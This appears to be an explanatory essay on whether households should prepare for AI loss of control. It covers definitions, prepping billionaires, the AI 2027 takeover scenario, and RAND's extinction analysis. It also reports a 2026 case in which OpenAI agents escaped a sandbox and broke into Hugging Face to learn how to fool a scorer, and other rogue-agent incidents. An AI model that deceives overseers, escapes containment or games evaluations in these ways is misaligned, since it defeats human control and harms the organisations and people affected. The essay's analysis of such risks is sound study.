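# Whether individuals should prepare for loss of control to advanced AI

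## What loss of control means and how people prepare for it

Researchers and governments use "loss of control" to mean a situation in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot easily regain it, or cannot regain it at all. The worry is older than working computers. The computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised it in the twentieth century, and Turing cited Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, according to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026).

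Most writing on loss of control concerns what governments and AI companies could do to keep control of advanced AI, rather than what individuals should do for themselves. Some people who fear disaster store food and medicine, build shelters, buy remote land, learn practical skills or stop planning for old age. Critics call this pointless, because no private preparations would survive a hostile machine far cleverer than the person who made them, or dangerous, because it would draw attention. The two groups often mean different events by "loss of control".

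### Definitions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition spoke of "no clear path to regaining control", a phrase that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps. The new definition includes cases where recovery is possible but extremely costly. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) had pointed out that the older wording left unclear whether such cases counted.

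Other definitions include much less severe events. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues observe that this would cover events that have already happened, such as a coding system wiping a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. One policy practitioner, in an interview for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), called the term "poorly defined to date". People who prepare for loss of control, for example by storing water, have the severe sense in mind.

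People could lose control of AI in two ways. In active loss of control, AI systems undermine human oversight by disabling monitoring, hiding what they are doing or resisting shutdown. In passive loss of control, people hand over one decision after another, because competitors do the same or because they trust the system, until the decisions are too complex or opaque for anyone to check. The distinction matters to households because passive loss might have no clear beginning. Stored food is useful in a sudden breakdown, but it is hard to say when a household would use it if authority shifted slowly and the shops stayed full.

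Takeover is the extreme form of loss of control, in which AI systems hold decisive power over humanity. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes the two, arguing that sufficient disruption alone can cause humans to lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, an AI system that wrecked enough power stations and payment networks could leave neither humans nor AI in charge.

An AI system is misaligned if its goals or behaviour differ from what its developers and users intend. It is hostile if it acts to kill, disable or subdue people, whether as an end or as a means to something else. It is superintelligent if it is far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. A system can have one of these properties without the others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always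 lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, so it was misaligned but harmless. A hostile system need not be superintelligent, and its hostility need not be accidental, since a person could build or instruct it to attack. People who claim that preparation is futile usually assume a system that is both hostile and superintelligent.

Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three requirements for active loss of control: systems must have the capabilities to undermine human control, they must have a propensity to use those capabilities that way, and people must deploy the systems where they have or can gain the access to do harm. Some experts doubt that systems will ever have these capabilities, or expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time, while others consider human extinction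 plausible.

### Degrees of loss of control

Loss of control can range from a deleted database to extinction, and Stix and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, have tried to divide up that range. They reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. They kept the 12 scenarios whose outcomes were concrete enough to price.

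They placed each of the twelve on two axes. Severity is how many people the event affects and how badly; persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. Economic cost stands in for both. The scale is logarithmic, with 0 at a cost of $1 and 100 at $550 trillion, the figure for human extinction:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

From this they derive three degrees:

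- **Deviation** covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are fairly easy to contain. Its upper limit is a cost of about $1.4 billion, or 62 on the scale. The limit comes from the threshold at which the US Department of Homeland Security, in 2011, counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event, with an adjustment for inflation.
- **Bounded loss of control** covers events that cause great damage or suffering and that people can contain only with difficulty, perhaps at great cost.
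- **Strict loss of control** covers events of maximal severity and permanence, such as the extinction of humanity.

The least costly of the twelve scenarios costs $30 billion, so none is small enough to count as a Deviation. Four end in extinction and the other eight in lesser disasters: two in the disruption of critical infrastructure, two in engineered pandemics, and one each in war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people. The eight offer some encouragement to people who prepare, because they are disasters with survivors. But the count reflects which scenarios writers chose to describe in detail, not how likely each outcome is. Stix and colleagues warn that extinction may be overrepresented among the twelve because its cost is so easy to estimate. They also used the same cost estimate for both axes, so their chart cannot distinguish a terrible event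 that ends in a week from a milder one that lasts for years, which is one of the first things a household would want to know.

Two further gaps matter for preparing. The first is that the middle band, from $1.4 billion to $550 trillion, spans a factor of nearly 400,000. It holds both events that most people would read about in the news and events that would kill a large part of the population. Within it, the important distinction for an individual is whether an event is a survivable disaster, meaning one bad enough to threaten lives but in which a household's preparations can still affect whether its members live. The second gap is at the top of the scale, where permanent loss of control does not have to mean extinction. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their study as too uncertain, but *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* allows for futures in which people never regain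 control and go on living, in conditions that range from dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity.

### Five kinds of preparation

Preparation is anything a person or household does in advance to fare better if people lose control of advanced AI. Prevention is work, speech, voting, giving or protest meant to make loss of control less likely. The two differ in aim, and the same person can do both. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has a well-known stock of emergency supplies. In September 2026 he also backed a call by Dario Amodei of the rival company Anthropic for AI developers to slow down, according to the Brazilian business magazine Exame (2026). An Anthropic researcher resigned that month over the industry's risk-taking and spoke publicly about it, which was prevention rather than preparation.

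Preparation itself comes in roughly five kinds.

The most ordinary preparation is stocking supplies and learning skills. American preppers, people who get ready for disasters, spent $11 billion on gear in 2023, according to a Finder.com survey in The Week's *Ready for the apocalypse*. The gear ranges from a $100 bucket of dried food at Costco to a $4,995 emergency bag with a night-vision scope. Some people also prepare physically. Exame reports that Reddit's chief, Steve Huffman, and a former chief, Yishan Wong, had eye surgery to depend less on glasses or contact lenses. Much of this is general resilience, meaning supplies, skills, health, savings and social ties that help in many kinds of disruption. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ calls a store of food and a generator common sense in a country with regular hurricanes and wildfires.

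Shelters and remote land cost more. Fortitude Ranch, a 50-acre compound in West Virginia with bunkers and stockpiled supplies, charges between $2,000 and $20,000 to join. The Vivos Group runs a site in South Dakota with 575 bunkers, each for 10 to 24 people, and the Czech firm Oppidum sells private bunkers from €7.5 million. Some people build only a room with filtered air, to protect against an engineered pathogen.

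Concealment means keeping others from knowing what one has or intends. Preppers call this "op-sec", a military term short for operational security. The Conversation's *We spoke to survivalists prepping for disaster* describes how they keep the location of their supplies secret from other people. Someone who fears AI might instead want to hide from a system that can read messages, posts and purchase records.

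Readiness to resist can mean having weapons, training, or plans to disconnect or sabotage machines, or simply having decided to fight. Fortitude Ranch keeps plenty of weapons to protect its residents, presumably from other people rather than machines.

The last kind of preparation is changing one's plans for money, work and family. A 34-year-old reader of the blog thezvi wrote that he now thinks less about life past 60 and saves less for it, though he does not plan to use up his existing savings. A few prominent AI safety researchers have stopped saving for retirement. Others in the industry draw nearly the opposite lesson and prepare for a world in which people survive but most have lost their economic security. Zershaaneh Qureshi, introducing a podcast interview about the people who build AI, lists among their motives a wish to secure their own future against a possible "permanent underclass".

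The distinction between private and visible applies across all these kinds. Visible opposition is resistance to AI, or readiness to resist it, that an outside observer could attribute to a named person. Storing water at home is private preparation. Signing a petition against superintelligence is visible opposition but not preparation. Owning a rifle and posting under one's own name about fighting the machines is both. A billionaire's bunker may be widely reported without expressing any opposition to AI, particularly if the billionaire is developing AI. People who argue that preparation makes a person a target often move between these cases without distinguishing them.

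### Who prepares, and for what

The best-documented case is Altman's, because he described it himself. In 2016 he told *The New Yorker* that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, batteries, water, Israeli military gas masks and potassium iodide, a drug that protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine, as well as land in Big Sur, on the Californian coast, that he could fly to. According to the blogger Chris Skinner (2025), AI attack was only one of three threats Altman had in mind, along with a lethal synthetic virus and nuclear war. *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society*, by Harrison Dupré, presents the supplies as preparation for an armageddon caused by AI, but the gas masks and iodide suit the other two threats better. Exame adds that Altman now says he has reinforced concrete basements, and that he said armed conflict had recently made him think harder about the matter.

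In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told his team, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can reason about as well as a person. He added that going in would be optional. The remark is second-hand but comes from people who were in the room. The journalist Karen Hao reported it in her book *Empire of AI*, for which she interviewed some 90 current and former OpenAI employees. According to Hetzner and Ivanova (2025), in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, Sutskever expected governments everywhere to want the technology badly, and thought its makers would need protection from other people rather than from the AI. Retellings tend to omit this reason. Their account doesn't indicate that anyone built the shelter.

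Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has an underground space on his estate in Hawaii. Reports put it at between 420 and 460 square metres, and Exame mentions a blast-resistant door. He has called it a "little shelter" and denied that it is a doomsday bunker. The more dramatic descriptions, such as a "vast underground city", come from anonymous sources who told *Wired* what they supposed the project to be. Fortune (2024) reports that construction crews on the site could not discuss their work with one another, and such secrecy encourages speculation. Fortune also mentions tunnels and bunkers belonging to Bill Gates and Elon Musk, but only as rumour, and there is no reason to treat these claims as more than that.

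The investor Peter Thiel became a New Zealand citizen in 2011 and planned a partly buried lodge there, but local authorities rejected the plan in 2022 to protect the landscape. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, once guessed that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires have some form of apocalypse insurance, which could be a bunker or an inconspicuous house abroad. He cited political uncertainty and a possible popular backlash against concentrated wealth.

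A new wave of such stories came in the autumn of 2026. *Der Spiegel*'s cover of 27 November presented technology billionaires as "dictators" of AI, and other outlets repeated the story with varying care. Glavcom's *Технологічні мільярдери створюють новий світовий порядок*, a Ukrainian summary, reports that some AI entrepreneurs are also taking global catastrophes into account, and cites Zuckerberg's shelter in Hawaii as an example. The headline of the Russian version, RBC's *Техномиллиардеры Цукерберг, Альтман и Маск готовятся к возможному концу цивилизации из-за ИИ* (2026), says Zuckerberg, Altman and Musk are preparing for the possible end of civilisation "because of AI". The personal details in these versions are mostly old, including Altman's 2016 list. Life.ru's *Spiegel раскрыл, как «ИИ-князья» из Кремниевой долины готовятся к апокалипсису* makes one claim that would be new if true,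 that AI companies are modelling a cyberattack that knocks out finance, the internet, power and water together. Life.ru is a weak source, and the exercise, if it exists, is corporate planning and tells us little about households.

Celebrity gossip is weaker evidence. RadarOnline's *Tom Cruise, Gwyneth Paltrow and More Stars Set 'Survival Plans'* (2026) attributes AI shelters to several celebrities, citing unnamed sources. One of its few direct quotations, from Kylie Jenner, is about earthquakes: "I am the most earthquake-ready person you would ever meet."

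Shelter sellers, who benefit from alarm of any kind, mostly attribute their sales to something other than AI. Ron Hubbard of the Texan firm Atlas Survival Shelters has said that fears of unrest since 2020 tripled his sales. According to posts in the Bulgarian Vesti.bg article *Оцеляването на най-богатите*, he reported ten times as many enquiries after the war with Iran began and another jump after the American midterm elections. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, who has advised very rich preppers, told The Independent that the event they dread may be a pandemic, a nuclear war or an uprising against people like themselves. Owning a bunker is therefore weak evidence that someone expects to lose control of AI, even if the owner is an AI executive, and it is even weaker evidence that the bunker would help if that happened.

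Whether anyone should copy these people depends on three questions. Would supplies, a shelter or a skill change who survives some of the outcomes that loss of control could bring? Could preparing make things worse, by drawing the attention of a hostile system or taking effort away from prevention? And how much preparation is worth doing when there is no agreed probability for any of those outcomes?

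## The argument that no shelter survives a hostile superintelligence

A contributor to a study of human resilience objected in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) that the study's questions took the continued existence of humans for granted, and that all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. Nobody disputes that, but it gives little reason to reject stored food or shelters unless loss of control would kill everyone, sheltered or not.

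A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends that stronger claim at length. The test case is the billionaire in a bunker: if even he would die, so would everyone else. Together with the work of better-known writers, the essay yields an argument with four premises:

1. A superintelligent AI would have a reason to get rid of people.
2. It would be able to kill nearly everyone.
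3. It would be able to find and kill whoever was left, and would have a reason to bother.
4. Nothing a household does beforehand would change that.

Anyone who grants all four has to accept that preparing for such an attack is a waste of effort.

### Dangers that pass and adversaries that stay

The classic private shelter protects against radioactive fallout, which is deadliest at the start. By a common rule of thumb, the dose rate falls tenfold for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion. After two days it is about a hundredth of what it was after one hour, and after two weeks about a thousandth. A family that stays underground for two weeks avoids most of the danger. The writer A. Nobody grants that rich people could sit out other disasters in much the same way, by waiting for the dust of an asteroid impact to settle, avoiding exposure in a pandemic, or living on their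 own food while society fell apart.

In all these cases the supplies only have to last longer than the hazard. Unlike fallout, a hostile AI that wins will still be there when the food runs out. It will probably have more factories and machines than on the first day, so waiting makes things worse for the people underground. Their shelter also wears out, and a bunker, as A. Nobody points out, depends on outside manufacturers and on people who know how to repair the air filters. There may also be nothing to come out to if the AI has rebuilt the surface for its own purposes.

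### The ending of *AI 2027*

The best-known account of such an attack is a single paragraph in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. The story has two endings, which diverge when a committee at OpenBrain, a fictional American company, must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, an AI system that shows signs of misalignment. In one ending, the company slows down and people remain in control. In the other, the committee votes six to four to keep using Agent-4.

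Agent-4 then builds a successor, Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 wins over the company and the US government with excellent advice and ordinary lobbying. It could plausibly launch a coup now, but people might still be able to switch it off, so it waits. By the end of 2028, the factories it manages produce a million robots a month. In 2029, America and China agree to replace their rival AIs with a joint one, Consensus-1, which is supposed to serve both countries but inherits the aims of the two AIs that designed it. For a while life is good. Most diseases can be cured, and people without real work live on a luxurious basic income.

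In the scenario, the robot economy has run out of room by early 2030. For about three months the AI Consensus-1 builds around people, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, until it decides that people are too much of an impediment. In mid-2030 it releases biological weapons that infect almost everyone unnoticed, then triggers them. Most people die within hours. Drones kill the few survivors, including "preppers in bunkers" and "sailors on submarines". Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies for study or revival, and the AI's machines spread through the solar system.

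Kokotajlo and his co-authors give the people in shelters only half a sentence, but unlike A. Nobody, they describe bunkers that work against the first attack. The occupants die later because the attacker stays, has drones to spare and faces no opponent. Even so, such a shelter would protect only the very few people already living in it, because the attack comes without warning at a time of peace and enormous prosperity.

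Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of superintelligence since the early 2000s, argues that a first strike by such a system would come without warning. A system able to defeat humanity would understand that revealing its intentions early could only help its opponents, so it would behave well until it was sure of winning. If he is right, a cellar of supplies an hour's drive away would be useless, because its owner would not know to leave in time.

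*AI 2027* shows how the four premises could come true together. It is not evidence that they will, and its writers say they are "not particularly attached" to this scenario, having explored many others.

### Whether an AI would have a reason to kill people

Writers on the subject usually suggest that an AI would kill people for one of two reasons. People might threaten it, by switching it off or building a rival, or they might occupy land and use energy that it wants. Consensus-1 acts for the second reason, since by 2030 people can no longer harm it.

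Both reasons are easier to imagine than to establish, and much of the writing on whether AI could kill everyone deliberately leaves out motive. Holden Karnofsky, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep designing AI systems that join forces against humanity. Michael Vermeer, who led a study of extinction risk at the American think tank RAND, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. A. Nobody ends with a conversation in which ChatGPT agrees that no one could survive. This agreement adds nothing to the argument, because the prompt had told ChatGPT to assume that the AI was trying to wipe out humanity and intended to leave no survivors.

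An AI might also seek control without wanting anyone dead. The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that warns of extinction from AI, gives a historical example in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. In 1940 German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, then surrendered. The Observatory uses the case to show how little killing a takeover requires, but the same case shows that a conqueror can leave nearly everyone alive. The Observatory replies that an AI in lasting control could bring about extinction later, "by any means and over any timespan". That is a serious answer for the species, but it matters a great deal to a household whether extinction takes a day or three centuries, because in the slower case everyone now living might die of old age.

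People often use the word "doom" without making this difference clear. Many AI researchers quote a p(doom), their best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some of them mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance at 99.99%, but nobody can tell from that number alone how likely he thinks it is that no one survives. The likelihood of outcomes with survivors needs separate treatment, but the premise that an AI would have a reason to kill people is clearly a large assumption.

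### Whether it could kill nearly everyone

The usual argument for this premise relies on superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI with "cognitive superpowers", able to hack computers across the world, manipulate people and invent overwhelming weapons. Karnofsky thinks AIs no cleverer than a skilled person would be dangerous enough if there were very many of them.

Karnofsky starts from the fact that training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. Suppose that around 2036 someone builds the first AI that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do. Using cost estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that the computing power used to train it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age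 population. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and multiply. People could shut them down at first, so they would recruit human allies or deceive the companies running them until they had their own property and servers. Like people planning a revolution, they would mostly avoid isolated, hopeless attacks and wait for a real chance of winning.

Karnofsky's argument makes takeover conceivable even if AI is not far more intelligent than humans, but it does not establish that everyone would die. He defines defeat as a situation in which "we could all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained", and people survive in two of those three cases. People who argue that shelter is futile also tend to overlook that an AI of roughly human ability, though more plausible than a godlike one, would have more trouble finding people who hide.

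The most detailed reply to the ending of *AI 2027* is Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025). Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks the scenario's dates are too early but accepts most of the story for the sake of argument. He objects to the ending because, in his reading, the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are today. He thinks this cannot be right in a world that has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can fit filters, lamps and sensors in buildings by then.

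Buterin guesses that better air could cut disease transmission by a factor of 4, instant infection tests by a factor of 3, and even a crude boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut transmission by a factor of 18. Measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, has an R0 usually put between 12 and 18, meaning that one infected person infects that many others on average when nobody is immune. The measures would bring that number down to about one or less, and an outbreak dies out if it falls below one. These guesses are for natural diseases, and Buterin gives no such figure for a pathogen designed to get round the defences. He adds that his biological arguments do not cover some other weapons in the scenario, such as mosquito-sized drones.

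Buterin does not claim that people would win. He writes that a full biological war with an AI would be "extremely dangerous" whatever they did. His point is that an attack likely to fail even in part might deter an AI that already holds a powerful position and could lose it. A clean and total victory would then be much less certain than *AI 2027* suggests. For the defences to save more than "a small community of hobbyists", he sets three conditions:

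- Local authorities that the hostile AI does not control must run physical security.
- The AI must not be able to hack everyone's defences at once.
- It must not dominate public information so completely that nobody wants to build defences at all.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, conceded part of this. He wrote that reality would probably be much less "clean" than the scenario, perhaps a messy war, and that he and his co-authors had been under pressure to keep the story short. He also agreed that a friendly AI of similar strength could prepare defences against any particular attack, but he doesn't expect one to exist. In the takeover ending, nobody learns to make an AI loyal to people, so the AIs that would have to design the filters and sensors are working against people. He thinks a friendly AI probably couldn't overcome even a six-month lead.

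In the same discussion, Abram Demski argued that if some defensive technology could really block a takeover, the allied AIs could fail to produce it or produce a poor version. Tom Davidson thought such sabotage might expose them, since human experts could notice good ideas that the AI had missed. He also thought a friendly AI could safely be six months behind, because a takeover and the physical infrastructure for it would take years. Yudkowsky asked why, if defence keeps up with attack, nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged.

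Much of the disagreement depends on whether people would have a comparably capable AI on their side. Buterin makes a good case that, if they do, a hostile superintelligence's total victory is far from guaranteed. Kokotajlo's answer is convincing only if people have no such AI. Hardly any household can influence whether they will, but it affects how much a household's own air filters would help.

### How hard it is to reach everyone

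RAND's report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) addresses the hardest part of killing everyone, which is reaching the last few people. Vermeer and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans seemed too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They then tried to disprove it by working out in detail how an AI might exploit nuclear war, disease and climate change. They counted only the death of every human as extinction, not the collapse of society or the death of most of the population. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) calls the exercise three simulations, which makes it sound more experimental than the work Vermeer describes.

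The team judged that even if an AI fired all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, the blasts, fallout and resulting winter would most likely leave survivors able to rebuild. Disease was a more plausible cause of extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the team thought that someone could probably design pathogens with a combined lethality close to 100%. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves once they saw what was happening, because the AI would have to infect them or kill them in some other way. Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, but manufactured gases far more potent than carbon dioxide could leave nowhere on Earth habitable.

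The hypothesis therefore held for nuclear weapons but not for the other two threats. Vermeer's conclusion is that extinction would be immensely difficult to bring about, and possible. An AI would need four things:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to get people's help and hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people

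The last is necessary because the first attack would not be enough, and the AI would have to keep acting after society had begun to collapse. In *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 has all four and attacks only after robots have taken over the economy.

An academic review, *Extinction of the human species*, sets a similar threshold for extinction. A catastrophe would have to kill virtually all humans across the wide range of environments they live in, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. But a household should be concerned with its own chance of survival. If a disease killed 99.99% of people at random, humanity would recover, but each person would have only a one in 10,000 chance of living. Deaths would not be random, however. The survivors in RAND's analysis are people who isolate themselves, which a household can arrange to do if it has some warning.

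The Existential Risk Observatory objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three familiar threats, and that the RAND team was trying to predict the plans of something far more intelligent than themselves. This is a fair objection to the claim that extinction is impossible, but it is weaker support for the claim that no one would survive. If no human can foresee what a superintelligence would do, no human can know that its plan would reach every valley and island. The Observatory admits that its scenario is speculative and that calculation could do little to prove or disprove it.

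### Whether it would pursue the survivors

A. Nobody's reason for expecting pursuit is that even one survivor would pose some risk to the AI, and that a rational system would eliminate any risk, even one of 0.000001%. This leaves out the cost. Drones that search forests are not doing anything else, and a plan that kills everyone at once may take longer to prepare than one that kills most people. An AI that weighed these things would go after the survivors only if

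p × L > C

where p is the probability that they would ever do it serious harm, L is what it would lose if they did, and C is the cost of finding and killing them. With A. Nobody's own figure for p, which is one in 100 million, L would have to be more than 100 million times C.

That could easily be so for Consensus-1. It has a solar system to lose and more drones than it needs, so L is enormous and C is close to zero. An AI that has barely won a war, with damaged power stations and few robots, might reasonably leave remote people alone, at least for a time. The argument that hunting down survivors isn't worth the resources therefore offers some comfort about weaker or damaged AIs, but almost none about a secure and powerful one. Waiting would also take few resources. A. Nobody says elsewhere in the essay that small groups living off the grid would pose no long-term threat, and that the AI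 could either wait for their technology to decay or kill them whenever convenient. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that it could not tolerate a single survivor.

The effort needed to hunt people down would also not protect everyone equally. An AI would lose least by leaving alone small groups far from any city, without electricity or machines and with nothing valuable in the ground beneath them. A commercial bunker complex that advertises its location, runs generators and houses people who hope to rebuild industry is easier to find and more of a threat. So even if an AI saved effort by not pursuing everyone, the people most likely to be spared would probably not be those who had bought shelters.

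If an AI covered the land with factories or let the planet overheat, remote groups would die as a side effect, and C would be zero. The futility argument is stronger in this form because the AI would not need to pursue survivors or take any particular interest in them.

### What a household can change

Filtered air, isolation and stored food might keep a household alive through a first attack that killed its neighbours, as they do for the preppers in *AI 2027*. But the household could do almost nothing against a superintelligence that had already won and was hunting survivors. Hiding well would make its members slightly harder to find, and larger stores would postpone the day when someone had to go outside. If the superintelligence had unlimited time to search, these measures would only delay their deaths.

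However, a shelter might help if an AI attacked before it met Vermeer's fourth requirement, being able to keep going without people. An AI that still depended on human technicians to run power stations and make replacement chips might kill a great many people and then break down as its own supplies failed. The danger would then pass, as fallout does, and a family with a few months of food and water could outlast it. The patient AIs that Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo describe would not attack this early, but a less capable one might.

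The futility argument therefore holds if an AI is determined to kill everyone, has the means to do it, can maintain itself without people and faces no opponent of similar strength. In that case, preparing will not save any household. RAND's findings and Buterin's reply give reasons to doubt that all four conditions would be met together. The argument fails as a general claim that loss of control means death for everyone and preparation is therefore pointless. That claim treats each condition as certain, including the AI's wish to kill, which Karnofsky and RAND deliberately set aside.

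Accepting the conditional version is also not a reason against storing food. A household that would die whatever it did loses only money and time by preparing. Whether preparation is worthwhile depends on the futures in which it could make a difference.

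## Outcomes between normal life and extinction

Many people who worry about AI think it will either leave everyone alive or kill everyone, in which case preparing would make no difference. They admit that some outcomes fall in between, but they imagine oppressive or very strange societies where most people are still alive, rather than a ruined world with a few survivors in bunkers.

The online post *Preparing for the apocalypse might help prevent it* argues that war, civil unrest or a breakdown of supply are likely to come sooner than extinction, because an AI could disempower people by controlling or wrecking their institutions and infrastructure without killing most of them. One reply takes nearly the opposite view. It says AI may turn out not to be very dangerous, so nobody needs to prepare. It may be lethal whatever people do, so preparing is useless. Or it may develop slowly and at worst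 bring down civilisation, which would leave plenty of time to prepare later. The person replying sees no significant chance of a sudden collapse in which today's preparations would help, but keeps some supplies for ordinary disasters.

Part of this disagreement comes from rounding. One per cent of the world's population is about 80 million people, so a disaster could kill tens of millions and still leave 99% of humanity alive. Anyone who recognises only two outcomes would have to file it under "everyone lives". A more useful list has at least seven:

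| Outcome | Could a household's earlier choices change its fate? |
|---|---|
| A contained incident | Hardly, because little of the harm reaches the home |
| Severe disruption of power, payments or supply | Yes, if the disruption ends before the household's supplies do |
| An AI-assisted pandemic or war | Often, depending on warning, location and luck |
| Gradual loss of human influence without violence | Not through supplies, though property and income might help for a time |
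| Takeover with most people alive | Very little, because the AI sets the conditions of life |
| Takeover with mass death | Sometimes, if the killing stops and the AI does not pursue survivors |
| Extinction | No, apart from possibly delaying death |

The first four can happen without any AI taking power.

### A contained incident: the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. An agent is an AI system that carries out many steps on its own towards a goal. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software, using a set of problems called ExploitGym, and had turned off the filters that stop its released models from attempting such attacks. OpenAI (2026) said the agents had no direct internet access, but found a previously unknown flaw in the program that supplied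 them with software packages and used it to get out.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later studied the agents' records. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes their findings. About 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and some 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI at first thought the agents wanted the test answers. METR and Redwood found that the agents already had a way to produce answers, and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. These agents were misaligned and did damage, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that they were trying to hurt anyone.

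The main victim was a company, Hugging Face. It reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruders had reached some internal datasets and taken several credentials, but it found no tampering with its public models and datasets. The only customer content the intruders opened was five datasets that seemed connected with cybersecurity tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

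California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) reports his allegations that the repairs occupied Hugging Face's security team for two weeks and that agents also entered a foreign government's databases containing health information. No court has tested these allegations.

Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own. Its monitoring system, which uses language models to separate real alarms from noise, detected the intrusion. Its staff then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert followed on 19 July, and the next day OpenAI found evidence that its agents had carried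 out the attack.

Nothing a household could have stored, built or learned would have changed any of this. The closest thing to a personal measure was Hugging Face's advice that users replace their access tokens, the digital keys to their accounts, and check for recent activity. That is sensible for a developer, but most families have no Hugging Face account. If the allegation about health records is true, the people affected could not have protected those records either, because a government held them.

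Similar incidents have continued. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026, in which agents taking part in an outside evaluation probed the research organisation's site and impersonated staff. They reached no private data. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Some earlier incidents affected individuals. One of Anthropic's models read a user's personal information during a test, and another downloaded user data from a real business and deleted records. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations that its models may have affected them.

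Contained incidents are the only outcome on the list with much direct evidence. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that tracks reports of AI systems acting outside human control, counted 11.3 incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, compared with a previous peak of 10.5 in March. California's complaint against OpenAI says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing and had made only 27 of these cases public. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

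These counts show that small losses of control are common. No one can estimate the probability of disaster from them, because a failed attempt may count as much as a serious breach, and the totals rise when people look harder for incidents.

### Disruption, pandemic and war

A similar group of agents might one day damage something that people depend on, such as a bank or a hospital, which Forlini mentions, or financial markets, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell has mentioned. If agents disabled payment systems or a power grid, even by accident, many households would be short of money, heat or food. Supplies that a family already had at home could then prevent serious illness or death, and they would only have to last until engineers repaired the damage.

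The break-in is also a reason to doubt that people could safely wait to prepare. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, but the public first heard of it on 16 July and learned who was behind it only on 21 July. If agents attacked food distribution in the same way, shops could be empty before customers knew what had happened. Even if AI develops slowly, as it may, it can still produce a sudden event, and people who had waited would then be trying to buy supplies at the same time as everyone else.

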